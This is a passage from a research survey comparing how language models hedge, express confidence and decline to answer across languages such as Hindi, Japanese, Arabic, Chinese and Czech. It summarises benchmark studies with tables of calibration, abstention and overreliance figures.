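| Amharic | 0.5% | 27.8% | 0% |

Accuracy was 70 points lower in Hindi than in English, but the answers were worded just as confidently. In Amharic the share of confident answers fell only because the other 72% of answers were unintelligible. No answer in any language contained an admission of not knowing. Hedges this rare can't do much to identify wrong answers. Even if every English hedge had been in a wrong answer, the AUROC would have been only 0.53. In Hindi the AUROC was exactly 0.5.

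GPT-3.5 replied in English to 19% of the Hindi questions, and 44% of those replies were correct. That leaves only 5% or 6% of the other replies correct, yet the labeller judged all of them confident. Token probabilities were somewhat more informative than the wording. Krause and colleagues found a weak to moderate correlation between correctness and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model, in every language except Hindi. Each language had only one labeller, so it is unknown how far another native speaker would have agreed. The model is also long out of date, since OpenAI had scheduled it for retirement in January 2024.

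Later models hedge differently across languages, at least when a prompt asks them to express confidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on 7,494 parallel exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, five with expressions of certainty and five with expressions of uncertainty, all supplied by speakers of the language. Three raters per language scored GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7, with 1 or 2 counted as weak ("It could be"), 3 to 5 as moderate ("It is likely") and 6 or 7 as strong ("It is definitely"). A classifier trained on these ratings labelled the Llama answers.

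In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak, compared with 4% in English and 9% in French. The share of strong expressions was 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. This broadly matches linguists' findings that Japanese speakers routinely soften statements, while German and Mandarin speakers use more strong expressions.

The English and Mandarin shares, however, are based on a minority of the answers. GPT-4o followed the requested format and gave an expression of confidence in only 29% of cases in English and 23% in Mandarin, compared with 77% in Japanese and 89% in French. Rathi and colleagues excluded the remaining cases. If GPT-4o was more likely to follow the format when its confidence was high, the English and Mandarin shares overstate how often it would use strong wording across all cases.

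The kind of text a model learns from may matter as much as the language. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compared small models with no instruction tuning. A model trained on Classical Chinese hedged more on familiar topics (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). In its training texts, officials often claim ignorance out of courtesy before giving a detailed answer, and a model that copies this polite formula will produce hedges unrelated to what it knows. Three Japanese models trained on Wikipedia and general web text hedged less than 1% of the time, the opposite of GPT-4o's behaviour in Japanese. The evidence is thin, since the English and Japanese tests used 5 to 20 questions of each type and measured hedging by counting keywords, and the largest model had under 2 billion parameters.

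Developers may also discourage hedging when they use one model to grade another's answers. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) gave a judge model pairs of equally correct answers that differed only in style, and it preferred the more assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. They regard this preference as specific to their task and protocol, not as a general bias against hedging. Training on such judgements would still favour assertive wording.

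### Can readers overrely on a model that hedges more?

Overreliance means accepting an answer that is wrong. To measure how much people rely on different wordings, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers with advanced proficiency for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening of the model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose either to use the answer or to look it up later. The experiment left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weak expressions in it.

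The table combines these reliance rates with the models' error rates on the exam questions. The last two rows show overreliance risk, the paper's term for the error rate of strongly worded answers multiplied by the share of strong wordings that people relied on.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: wrong, all questions | 19.0% | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o: wrong, strong wording | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
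| Llama 3.1 8B: wrong, all questions | 40.6% | 62.8% | 77.0% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: wrong, strong wording | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| People relied on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong less often than its answers overall in all four languages, so its strong wording carried some information. Llama 3.1 8B's strong wording carried almost none. Llama's German results look suspect, though, because 23% accuracy is below chance on four-option questions and Meta says the model supports German.

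GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, yet its overreliance risk there was nearly 1.6 times that in English. Its strongly worded answers were wrong about 1.3 times as often in Japanese as in English, and participants relied on strong wording about 1.2 times as often. They also relied more on weak and moderate expressions in Japanese. The same people answered in both languages, so the difference can't come from Japanese speakers being more trusting.

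One plausible explanation is that readers discount hedges in a language where hedging is routine. For example, two speakers might each be right 75% of the time, but one hedges 10% of her right statements and 40% of her wrong ones, while the other hedges 60% and 90%. By the formula above, their hedges distinguish right statements from wrong ones equally well, with an AUROC of 0.65. But the first speaker is right 43% of the time when she hedges and 82% when she doesn't, compared with 67% and 92% for the second. A listener who knows their habits should therefore rely more on the second speaker, whether or not she hedges. If Japanese readers bring expectations like these to a model, they will rely on its answers more in Japanese, whatever the wording. That is reasonable only if the model's hedges are as informative as a person's.

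More hedging can therefore leave readers no better protected. The share of all answers that are both wrong and relied on is

$$\sum_{m} P(m)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid m)\,P(\text{relied on} \mid m)$$

where $m$ runs over the kinds of wording. Take a model that is wrong 20% of the time however it words its answers. In one language it hedges 10% of them, and readers rely on 30% of the hedged answers and 65% of the rest. They then accept 12.3 wrong answers in every hundred. In another language it hedges 60% of its answers, but readers rely on 55% of the hedged ones and 80% of the rest, and they accept 13.

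Unlike this sum, the published overreliance risk covers only strong wording and doesn't account for how often the model uses it. Since most of GPT-4o's Japanese expressions were weak, the figures don't show that Japanese readers would accept more wrong answers in total. The calculation also combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography questions, and assumes that people rely on strongly worded answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong.

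Answers with no expression of confidence may be a bigger problem. People relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." even more than on ones that expressed strong confidence, and models seldom express their confidence unless prompted to.

### How native speakers rate hedges

Hedges are vague even within one language. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Terranova and colleagues therefore collected ranges instead of single numbers. They had GPT-5 mini write answers in each of their seven languages at four intended levels of certainty (lowest, low, moderate and high), then selected 80 expressions per language, 560 in all. Native speakers gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer being correct. The instructions gave the example of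 "I am quite sure the answer is A", with a range of 60 to 90.

For each expression they fitted a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. If rater $i$ gave the range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and $F(x)$ is the probability that the curve assigns to values below $x$, the fit maximises

$$\sum_i \log\bigl[F(u_i) - F(l_i)\bigr]$$

The fitted curve is the one that puts as much probability as possible inside the raters' ranges. If all the ranges for a phrase overlap, any curve narrow enough to fit inside the overlap gets the maximum score. The width of a fitted curve may therefore understate how vague each rater found the phrase, but its centre is easier to interpret.

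| Language | Raters kept | Average range | Expressions that split raters into two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10 | 47–69% | 11 of 80 |
| Hindi | 7 | 39–68% | 10 of 80 |
| Chinese | 8 | 41–66% | 1 of 80 |
| English | 10 | 39–61% | 11 of 80 |
| French | 10 | 37–63% | 4 of 80 |
| German | 10 | 37–61% | 3 of 80 |
| Japanese | 9 | 34–60% | 20 of 80 |

The languages differed most at the extremes. At the lowest level, Italian and Hindi raters gave significantly higher values than raters in each of the other five languages. At the highest level, Japanese raters gave lower values than raters in each of the other six. Differences at the moderate level were small, and only two of the 21 language pairs differed significantly.

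The results for the second-lowest level are less clear. Terranova and colleagues write that Italian and Hindi speakers rated low-certainty expressions higher, but their table puts English and German above Hindi and Italian at this level, with Japanese and Chinese at the bottom. The table is probably misprinted. It reports eight significant differences between pairs of languages, but the printed order should give at least twelve, because the top two languages would differ even more from the bottom two than from the middle two. Eight would be expected if Italian and Hindi were both above the other four languages.

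Japanese raters also disagreed most among themselves. For a quarter of the expressions, their ranges fell into two separate groups, often when a phrase hedged twice, as in "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some raters took this to mean almost no confidence, and others low to moderate confidence. The task may have contributed to the disagreement, because the scale ran from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and a rater could reasonably place a blind guess among four options near either 0 or 25.

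These ratings do not show that an Italian speaker hears the same hedge as stronger than a German speaker does. GPT-5 mini wrote the expressions separately in each language, and its weakest Italian phrases may have been stronger than its weakest German ones. Native speakers did not check the phrases in every language before the rating. Each group of raters also judged only its own language, whereas Rathi and colleagues compared the same people across two languages.

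Seven to ten raters per language is a small sample for estimating how speakers of that language read a phrase. The study also excluded raters who put the bottom of their range below 40% for a high-certainty phrase, or the top above 60% for a low-certainty one. This rule removes careless answers, but it may also remove people who read hedges differently. It excluded three of the ten Hindi raters, two of the ten Chinese raters and none of the English raters. Neither this study nor the reliance study included a low-resource language.

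Even in English, models and readers may understand a hedge differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human ratings of 115 English expressions, averaging 336 ratings each, and used them to convert the wording of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into scores. The scores ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. The models also often used "possible" to express less uncertainty than people take it to mean. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 interpreted some English probability words as people do, but not others, and that its interpretation also diverged in Chinese contexts.

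### When a literal translation changes the confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a fixed range to each probability phrase in its reports. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, and the Chinese edition translates it as 可能 (*kěnéng*). Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked Chinese readers what probability this word implied. The median answer was 50%, both among 84 university students and among 105 people in a city park. Both groups also gave a median of 50% for the IPCC's Chinese phrase for "about as likely as not".

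If a model attaches "likely" to answers that are correct 70% of the time, an English reader who takes the word to mean 70% is well calibrated. If the model uses 可能 for the same answers in Chinese and a reader takes it to mean 50%, the model sounds underconfident to that reader, whose calibration error is 0.20, even though the model's accuracy and internal confidence have not changed. The Brier score is 0.21 for the English reader's estimates and 0.25 for the Chinese reader's, the score for treating every answer as a coin toss.

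A translation can also make a model sound too certain. The IPCC's Chinese phrase for "unlikely" literally means "impossible", and 51% of the students took it to mean a probability of zero. If a model used that phrase for claims that are true one time in five, about half of such readers would rule them out.

The IPCC example somewhat overstates the role of translation, since British readers also missed many of the intended ranges, though usually by less. Harris and colleagues could not separate translation errors from cultural differences in how people read such phrases, and they showed the phrases without surrounding sentences. But Rathi and colleagues' ratings of GPT-4o's wording show similar mismatches. Raters judged "It is likely" to be moderate in English, but its close German equivalent, "Es ist wahrscheinlich", to be weak. They judged the French "Je pense que c'est" ("I think it is")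 to be moderate, but the Japanese だと思う (*da to omou*), which also means "I think", to be weak.

Harris and colleagues recommend printing numbers beside hedging words, since a figure such as 70% needs no translation. For language models, this solves the problem of interpretation, but the number must still match how often answers given with that confidence are correct.

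## Does a model that lacks the answer guess or decline, depending on the language?

Suppose a model gets the same 1,000 questions in English and in another language, B. In English it answers 500 correctly, gets 300 wrong and declines 200. In language B it answers 250 correctly, gets 600 wrong and declines 150. The share of all questions it declines falls only from 20% to 15%. But its non-hallucination rate, the share it declines of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, halves from 40% (200 of 500) to 20% (150 of 750).

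The number of wrong answers doubles, partly because the model knows less in language B and partly because it guesses more readily. If a model fails to answer $F$ questions correctly and has a non-hallucination rate of $r$, it gives $W = F(1-r)$ wrong answers. The increase from English to B is then

$$W_B - W_{\text{en}} = (F_B - F_{\text{en}})(1 - r_{\text{en}}) + F_B\,(r_{\text{en}} - r_B)$$

which here is $250 \times 0.6 + 750 \times 0.2 = 150 + 150$. Half of the 300 extra wrong answers come from lost knowledge and half from guessing. The split is only a guide, because taking language B as the baseline gives 200 and 100 instead.

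### Most models guess as often in Arabic as in English

*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of six Arabic-centred models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners, compares 34 models on SimpleQA Verified and an Arabic version of it. A Gemma 4 model translated the 1,000 questions, and people verified all the translations. Models that can reason before answering did so at a high effort setting.

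Most of the models almost never abstain in either language. Among the 25 open-weight models outside the Jais 3 family, the median non-hallucination rate (the share of failures on which a model abstains) is 4% in English and 5% in Arabic. The two rates are within five points of each other for 27 of the 34 models. But a model that abstains on 4% of its failures in English can't abstain much less in Arabic, so models with such low rates provide little evidence about whether caution in English carries over to Arabic.

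The ten models with an English rate above 40% are more informative. They are the six Jais 3 models, Claude Sonnet 5, MiniMax-M3 and two small Gemma 4 models. Five of them have a rate 6 to 23 points lower in Arabic than in English, and the other five differ by less than four points. The Jais 3 models range from 80% to 94% in English and from 68% to 84% in Arabic.

The report gives each model's non-hallucination rate $r$ and F-score $F$, which together determine how many of the $N$ questions it answered correctly:

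$$C = \frac{F\,N\,(2 - r)}{2 - F\,r}$$

For the models below, this formula gives values within 0.1 of a whole number, as it should if the published scores are consistent. The other two counts follow from $C$ and $r$.

| Model | English: correct / wrong / declined | Arabic: correct / wrong / declined | Non-hallucination rate, English | Non-hallucination rate, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 256 / 272 / 472 | 249 / 445 / 306 | 63% | 41% |
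| Jais 3 375B | 30 / 63 / 907 | 54 / 220 / 726 | 94% | 77% |
| Jais 3 7B | 29 / 154 / 817 | 29 / 308 / 663 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 / 168 / 817 | 13 / 150 / 837 | 83% | 85% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 215 / 433 / 352 | 218 / 428 / 354 | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 722 / 276 / 2 | 722 / 274 / 4 | 1% | 1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 gave almost as many correct answers in Arabic as in English, but 173 more wrong ones. By the formula above, nearly all of that increase comes from answering more often instead of declining. The 7-billion-parameter Jais 3 model got 29 questions right in both languages and gave exactly twice as many wrong answers in Arabic as in English. Each model failed to give a correct answer to about the same number of questions in both languages, so differences in the difficulty of those questions probably don't explain much of the drop.

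Claude answered the same number of questions correctly in Arabic and English, but it attempted 694 in Arabic and 528 in English. It may therefore know somewhat less in Arabic and make up the difference with lucky guesses.

Grading errors could also lower the Arabic rate, if the grading model marked some Arabic refusals as wrong answers. But it would have had to do this for Claude and the larger Jais 3 models and not for MiniMax-M3 or Gemma 4 E2B. That is possible if the models phrase their refusals differently, but it seems unlikely to explain a 23-point gap.

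Surprisingly, the Jais 3 models guess more in Arabic, even though they were built for it. The developers started each one from a finished model in another family, K2 Horizon, and trained it further in Arabic and English. Only about 7% of K2 Horizon's pre-training mixture was multilingual text. The developers did not isolate which part of the training produced the abstention, so they can't say why it is weaker in Arabic. The model may have learned to admit ignorance mainly in English, and this may have carried over only in part.

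A model can have a high non-hallucination rate and still not be useful, because it may answer few questions. The largest Jais 3 model attempted only 93 of the 1,000 questions in English and 274 in Arabic. Its F-score was higher in Arabic, at 8.5% compared with 5.5% in English, because the F-score rewards guessing. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, the model scores −33 in English and −166 in Arabic.

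A high rate of declining doesn't guarantee few wrong answers either. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever declined, but it gave fewer wrong answers in Arabic than Claude (274 compared with 445) because it knew far more of the facts. For someone asking in Arabic, a more knowledgeable model that always guesses can be the safer choice, at least on questions like these.

### The test and the effort setting can matter more than the language

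Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiniMax-M3 abstained at nearly the same rates in English and Arabic on SimpleQA Verified. Nemotron abstained on 2.8% of its failures in English and 3% in Arabic, and MiniMax-M3 on 44.8% and 45%. *Jais 3* reports the Arabic rates alongside much higher ones, 83% for Nemotron and 92% for MiniMax-M3, but the higher rates come from AA-Omniscience, a different test, in English, so the gaps are not evidence of a language difference.

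Abstention rates differ far more between the tests than between languages in the data. Gemini 3.8 Flash never declined on SimpleQA Verified in either language, but on AA-Omniscience it abstained on 54% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The instructions may explain much of this, since Jackson and colleagues instruct models on AA-Omniscience to answer only when confident. The questions also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. A comparison of languages is only meaningful if both use the same prompt and questions.

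Jais 3 models also abstain less when they reason less. At the low effort setting, every model's non-hallucination rate on SimpleQA Verified falls below 3% in both languages, and the language gap disappears because the models almost never abstain. On AA-Omniscience, they still abstain on 22% to 62% of their failures at low effort, compared with 70% to 86% at high effort.

The English F-score of the largest Jais 3 model rises from 5.5% at high effort to 13.4% at low effort. Because the model abstained so rarely at low effort, this score implies a little over 130 correct answers and at least 840 wrong ones, compared with 30 correct and 63 wrong at high effort. At high effort, it therefore declined about 100 questions that it could have answered correctly.

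### Refusing the wrong questions in Chinese

The non-hallucination rate is based only on a model's failures, so it can't show whether a model declines questions it could have answered. Tan, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured refusals of answerable and unanswerable questions separately in *UAQFact*. They built 6,985 questions of each kind from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and wrote them all in both English and Chinese. One unanswerable question is who both edited the *Enneads*, an ancient work of philosophy, and acted in the film *The Sixth Sense*, since no one did both.

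A reply counted as a refusal if it contained words of denial, apology or abstention, a method that agreed closely with human judgement. So a reply that correctly says the person in question doesn't exist counts as a refusal. The larger the difference between a model's refusal rates on questions with and without an answer, the better it separates the two. The open-weight models in the table have about 7 billion parameters.

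| Model | English: unanswerable / answerable refused | Difference | Chinese: unanswerable / answerable refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 38.8% / 17.9% | 20.9 | 23.7% / 13.7% | 10.0 |
| Mistral 0.2 | 62.2% / 31.3% | 30.9 | 49.5% / 41.6% | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.1% / 29.0% | 30.1 | 48.6% / 32.0% | 16.6 |
| GLM4 | 55.1% / 31.2% | 23.8 | 47.0% / 32.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.5% / 12.3% | 54.2 | 57.4% / 19.0% | 38.4 |
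| GPT-4o mini | 85.1% / 42.2% | 42.9 | 45.8% / 27.7% | 18.1 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7% / 22.4% | 63.3 | 63.9% / 29.3% | 34.5 |

All seven models distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions less well in Chinese than in English. Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini refused fewer questions of both kinds in Chinese, so part of their change is a general shift toward answering. The other five refused fewer unanswerable questions but more answerable ones. Mistral's overall refusal rate barely changed, from 46.7% in English to 45.5% in Chinese, but the gap between its refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions fell from 31 percentage points to 8.

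GPT-4's AUROC for telling the two kinds of question apart, calculated with the same formula as for hedges, falls from 0.82 in English to 0.67 in Chinese. Mistral's falls from 0.65 to 0.54, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

A model should refuse an answerable question when it doesn't know the answer, and all seven models were less accurate in Chinese. Tan and colleagues also report each model's accuracy on the answerable questions, so a rough non-hallucination rate is the share it refused divided by the share it did not answer correctly. By this estimate, the rate falls from 85% in English to 52% in Chinese for GPT-4o mini, from 38% to 21% for Llama 3 and from 68% to 52% for Mistral. It falls by 6 to 8 percentage points for GPT-4 and GLM4, and hardly changes for Qwen2.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

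These estimates may exaggerate the drop. The accuracy figures count only exact matches with a list of accepted answers. If the list omits more correct answers in Chinese than in English, the Chinese rates will be too low. The comparison of unanswerable questions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on matching answers.

Missing knowledge does not seem to explain the results for the two strongest models. To check whether the models knew the facts behind the unanswerable questions, Tan and colleagues also asked four-option questions, such as who edited the *Enneads*. GPT-4 passed this test for 82% of the questions in English and 83% in Chinese, and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 69% and 77%. Yet both were much worse at recognising the unanswerable questions in Chinese. Llama 3's pass rate dropped from 73% in English to 53% in Chinese, so missing knowledge could account for some of its decline.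 However, picking a fact from four options is easier than recalling it unaided, so GPT-4 may still have been less able to recall the same facts in Chinese.

When the prompt supplied the facts and split the reasoning into steps, the proprietary models no longer did worse in Chinese. The difference between their two refusal rates averaged 65 points in English and 73 in Chinese, so they could evidently draw the right conclusion in Chinese once they had the facts. The open-weight models gained more from the help in English, which widened the gap between the languages from 14 points to 25. They appear to have had trouble with the reasoning as well, or with following the longer Chinese prompt.

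All seven models date from 2023 or 2024. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones separated the two kinds of question better. Newer models may therefore have a smaller gap, but this report includes no equivalent test of them.

### More abstention in Czech

One older Claude model did the opposite in Czech. The blogger jancervenka (2025) translated all 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Czech, spending about 40 hours correcting GPT-4o's translations. The grader followed OpenAI's instructions, with added examples of when to accept a translated name.

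| Model, in Czech | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 347 | 3,913 | 66 | 2% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 1,345 | 2,904 | 77 | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 828 | 1,277 | 2,221 | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1,225 | 2,329 | 772 | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 338 | 2,575 | 1,413 | 35% |

The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions in Wei and colleagues' English results and 51% in Czech. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it declined 49% in English and 63% in Czech (its non-hallucination rate). Its accuracy fell from 29% in English to 19% in Czech, but it also got fewer questions wrong, 30% instead of 36%.

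jancervenka concludes that models are more likely to hallucinate when they attempt an answer in Czech. That is true of the attempted questions, of which Claude got 61% wrong in Czech and 56% in English. But because it attempted so many fewer, a user who asked it the same list of questions would have seen fewer false answers in Czech.

The two sets of results come from separate runs with slightly different grading instructions, which could explain a small difference but less easily a rise of 14 points. An update to the same model had a larger effect. Four months later, the October version abstained on only 25% of its failures in Czech. It also answered more questions correctly, so the update may have made it more knowledgeable and more likely to guess.

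GPT-4o declined to answer at about the same rate in English and Czech. It declined about 1% of the questions in English and 2% in Czech, although the English figure comes from Wei and colleagues, who tested an earlier version of the model.

### Beyond short questions in Arabic, Chinese and Czech

*KoSimpleQA* (2025) tested models on short factual questions about Korea, in Korean and in English translation. For some models, both the share of correct answers and the share of questions not attempted changed with the language. Because the facts were the same in both versions, a difference in subject matter is unlikely to explain these changes. This adds evidence that language can matter, but it doesn't establish that models generally abstain less in Korean.

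Mathematics is another exception to the idea that models admit ignorance best in English. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested whether models recognise unsolvable problems in English, French and Greek. With an ordinary prompt, two Qwen3 models recognised more unsolvable problems in Greek than in English and refused fewer solvable ones. When told in a second prompt that a problem might be unsolvable, the Qwen3 models and Gemma 4 31B recognised similar shares of the unsolvable problems in all three languages, but wrongly refused more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English.

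With that prompt, training a model further in a particular language appeared to make it abstain more in that language, on both solvable and unsolvable problems. The opposite happened with Jais 3 in Arabic. The two results need not conflict, because recognising that a problem has no solution is a different task from recognising that one doesn't know a fact. But they suggest that adapting a model to a language doesn't consistently make it more or less likely to decline.

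*HealMed* (2026) is a medical test in nine languages, including low-resource ones, with translations that medical experts reviewed. It counted explicit refusals by four proprietary models on open-ended questions, with 400 replies per model in each language. GPT-4o refused no questions in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. Across all languages combined, GPT-5.4 refused two questions, o4-mini one and Gemini 3 Flash none.

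GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no apparent drop in answer quality in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.4's answers averaged 4.35 in these languages and 4.31 in the higher-resource ones, while Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 3.93 in both groups. These low rates therefore don't seem to show that the two models guess in Swahili and Zulu instead of admitting ignorance.

The eight open-weight models in *HealMed*'s test got worse in the lower-resource languages. Across all ten models with scored answers, 10% of replies scored below 3 in English, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. *HealMed* reports refusal rates only for the proprietary models, so it doesn't show whether the weaker models tried to decline. Those rates also leave out replies that admit some uncertainty but still offer information, and a model may refuse because it is cautious about giving medical advice,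 not because it lacks the answer.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions to six commercial chatbots with web search. The questions were in six languages and based on BBC news reports from the same day. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89% to 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97% in English to 90% in Hindi, and GPT-5 from 89% to 75%.

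Some of this gap arises because the Hindi reports covered more local news, but it remained when Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic. In Hindi, the chatbots often answered from an English source that gave a different detail. For example, the BBC's Hindi report put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English sources gave 10% to 12%. The searches ran from servers in the United States, which may have made English sources more prominent than they would be for users in India.

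The main test offered five options and no way to decline, so it can't show whether the chatbots would have admitted they lacked an answer. In a smaller test without answer options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower, but the graders marked replies such as "I could not find" as incorrect, so the errors include abstentions as well as false answers. Only the false-premise questions offered "Insufficient information to answer" as an option, and those were all in English.

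To abstain when it should, a chatbot that uses search also has to notice when a source doesn't match the question. Otherwise, it may find an article on the right subject and give a plausible figure from it that answers a different question. Training a model to admit gaps in its memory might do little to prevent this kind of error.

Current models most often behave the same in English and Arabic, mainly because most of them guess in both. The clearest cases of more guessing outside English are Claude Sonnet 5, the four largest Jais 3 models and several of the older models tested in Chinese. The main case of more declining on factual questions is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Czech. None of these results include a non-hallucination rate for Hindi, Swahili or any other language with much less text than Arabic. Extrapolating from resource level would be risky, because *How Much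 Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) found no correlation between resource level and hallucination rates in long answers across 30 languages.

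## Do translated and locally written questions give the same picture?

Most of the results so far come from parallel questions, which researchers usually write in English and translate into the other languages. The questions cover the same facts in every language, so a gap between English and Hindi can't be due to more obscure facts in the Hindi set. But translators make mistakes, and English speakers chose the topics. Someone in Jaipur is more likely to ask about a local festival than about an American television series.

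Locally sourced questions, which speakers of a language write about matters relevant to them, avoid both problems, but each language gets different questions. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,000 questions in Chinese, and GPT-4o answered 59% of them correctly, compared with 38% on the English SimpleQA. This is probably because the Chinese questions were easier for it, not because it knows more in Chinese. Different questions can also produce gaps in calibration or abstention.

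### How mistranslation looks like overconfidence

A mistranslated question usually lowers the model's score. The model may answer the translated question correctly, but the grader compares its reply with the answer to the original and marks it wrong. The mistranslation gives no reason for the model's confidence to be lower.

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, which presents the KoLasSimpleQA test, contains a likely example of a mismatched question pair. The Chinese question asks who completed a treatise on mathematics, but the reference answer is a Cantonese opera singer. The English version asks which opera singer a certain performer trained under, which fits the answer. The mismatch may exist only in the printed figure, but if it is also in the dataset, a grader would mark the correct mathematician wrong.

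Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 questions. It is 90% confident on 600 of them and gets 540 right, and 30% confident on the other 400 and gets 120 right. A translator then mistranslates a random subset of the questions, so every answer to them is marked wrong, but the model's confidence stays the same.

| Questions broken | Accuracy | Accuracy at 90% confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
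| None | 66.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 0.82 |
| 5% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 3.3% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 59.4% | 81.0% | 6.6% | 0.77 |

The model now looks overconfident and slightly worse at ranking its answers, although it hasn't changed. Measured accuracy falls most among the most confident answers, because more of them were right to begin with.

The damage to ECE has a limit. With the outcomes $y_i$ and confidences $c_i$ of the Brier score, ECE can be written as

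$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m}(y_i - c_i)\Bigr|$$

If confidence stays the same, turning one right answer into a wrong one changes ECE by at most $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of questions. Mistranslating 5% of the questions therefore can't raise ECE by more than 5 points, and mistranslation alone could cause a 20-point gap only if it affected at least 20% of the questions.

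Translation errors can raise or lower abstention. A model may decline to answer if a name is garbled, which raises its non-hallucination rate. If the translation is fluent but refers to the wrong event, the model will probably answer incorrectly.

Machine translation increases these risks. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compares human and Google Translate translations of the same questions. All 11 models scored lower on the machine translations, by 2% to 34% of their score on the human ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.97), but the estimated difficulty of some languages shifted by up to 12 points. Machine translation may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but misleading about which languages they handle badly. *MultiLoKo* measures only accuracy, but if accuracy fell without a matching fall in confidence, the models would appear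 overconfident.

### General questions and questions about one culture

*MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared general questions with questions about one language's culture, using English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The general questions came from four English tests of trivia, science, common sense and school mathematics. GPT-4 translated them, then compared each question's five versions in pairs. Xue and colleagues dropped any question with more than two mismatches among its ten pairs. That removed 38% of the trivia questions but only one of the 1,319 mathematics problems, perhaps because trivia questions contain more names and titles.

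The table averages results over the four tests and three measures of confidence: token probabilities, P(True) and verbalised confidence.

| | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: ECE | 23.0% | 29.8% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5: AUROC | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | 22.8% | 22.6% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

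English had the best calibration, except that Llama was just as well calibrated in French. AUROC hardly differed between languages, so confidence was closer to accuracy in English but little better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

On the trivia questions alone, ECE was about 20 points higher in Thai than in English for both models. Language experts checked 50 of the Thai trivia translations and judged 4% wrong. The true error rate could be higher because the sample was small, but even a rate of 10% could explain at most half of the gap.

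Zhou and colleagues found nearly the opposite on multiple-choice exams, where the gap in AUROC was more consistent than the gap in ECE. Lucky guesses, which lower AUROC on multiple-choice tests, could explain this. GPT-3.5's results fit that explanation, since its AUROC on the five-option common-sense test was 0.65 in English and 0.56 to 0.61 in the other languages, while English had no lead on trivia. But Llama's results don't fit, since its AUROC in English was the highest of the five languages on trivia and only the third highest on the common-sense test.

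GPT-4 wrote 200 questions about each of the five cultures, and 857 in total passed the same filter. Xue and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B was most accurate and gave the best confidence estimates when the prompt was in the language of the culture. They show this only in heatmaps, and the pattern is clearest for token probabilities.

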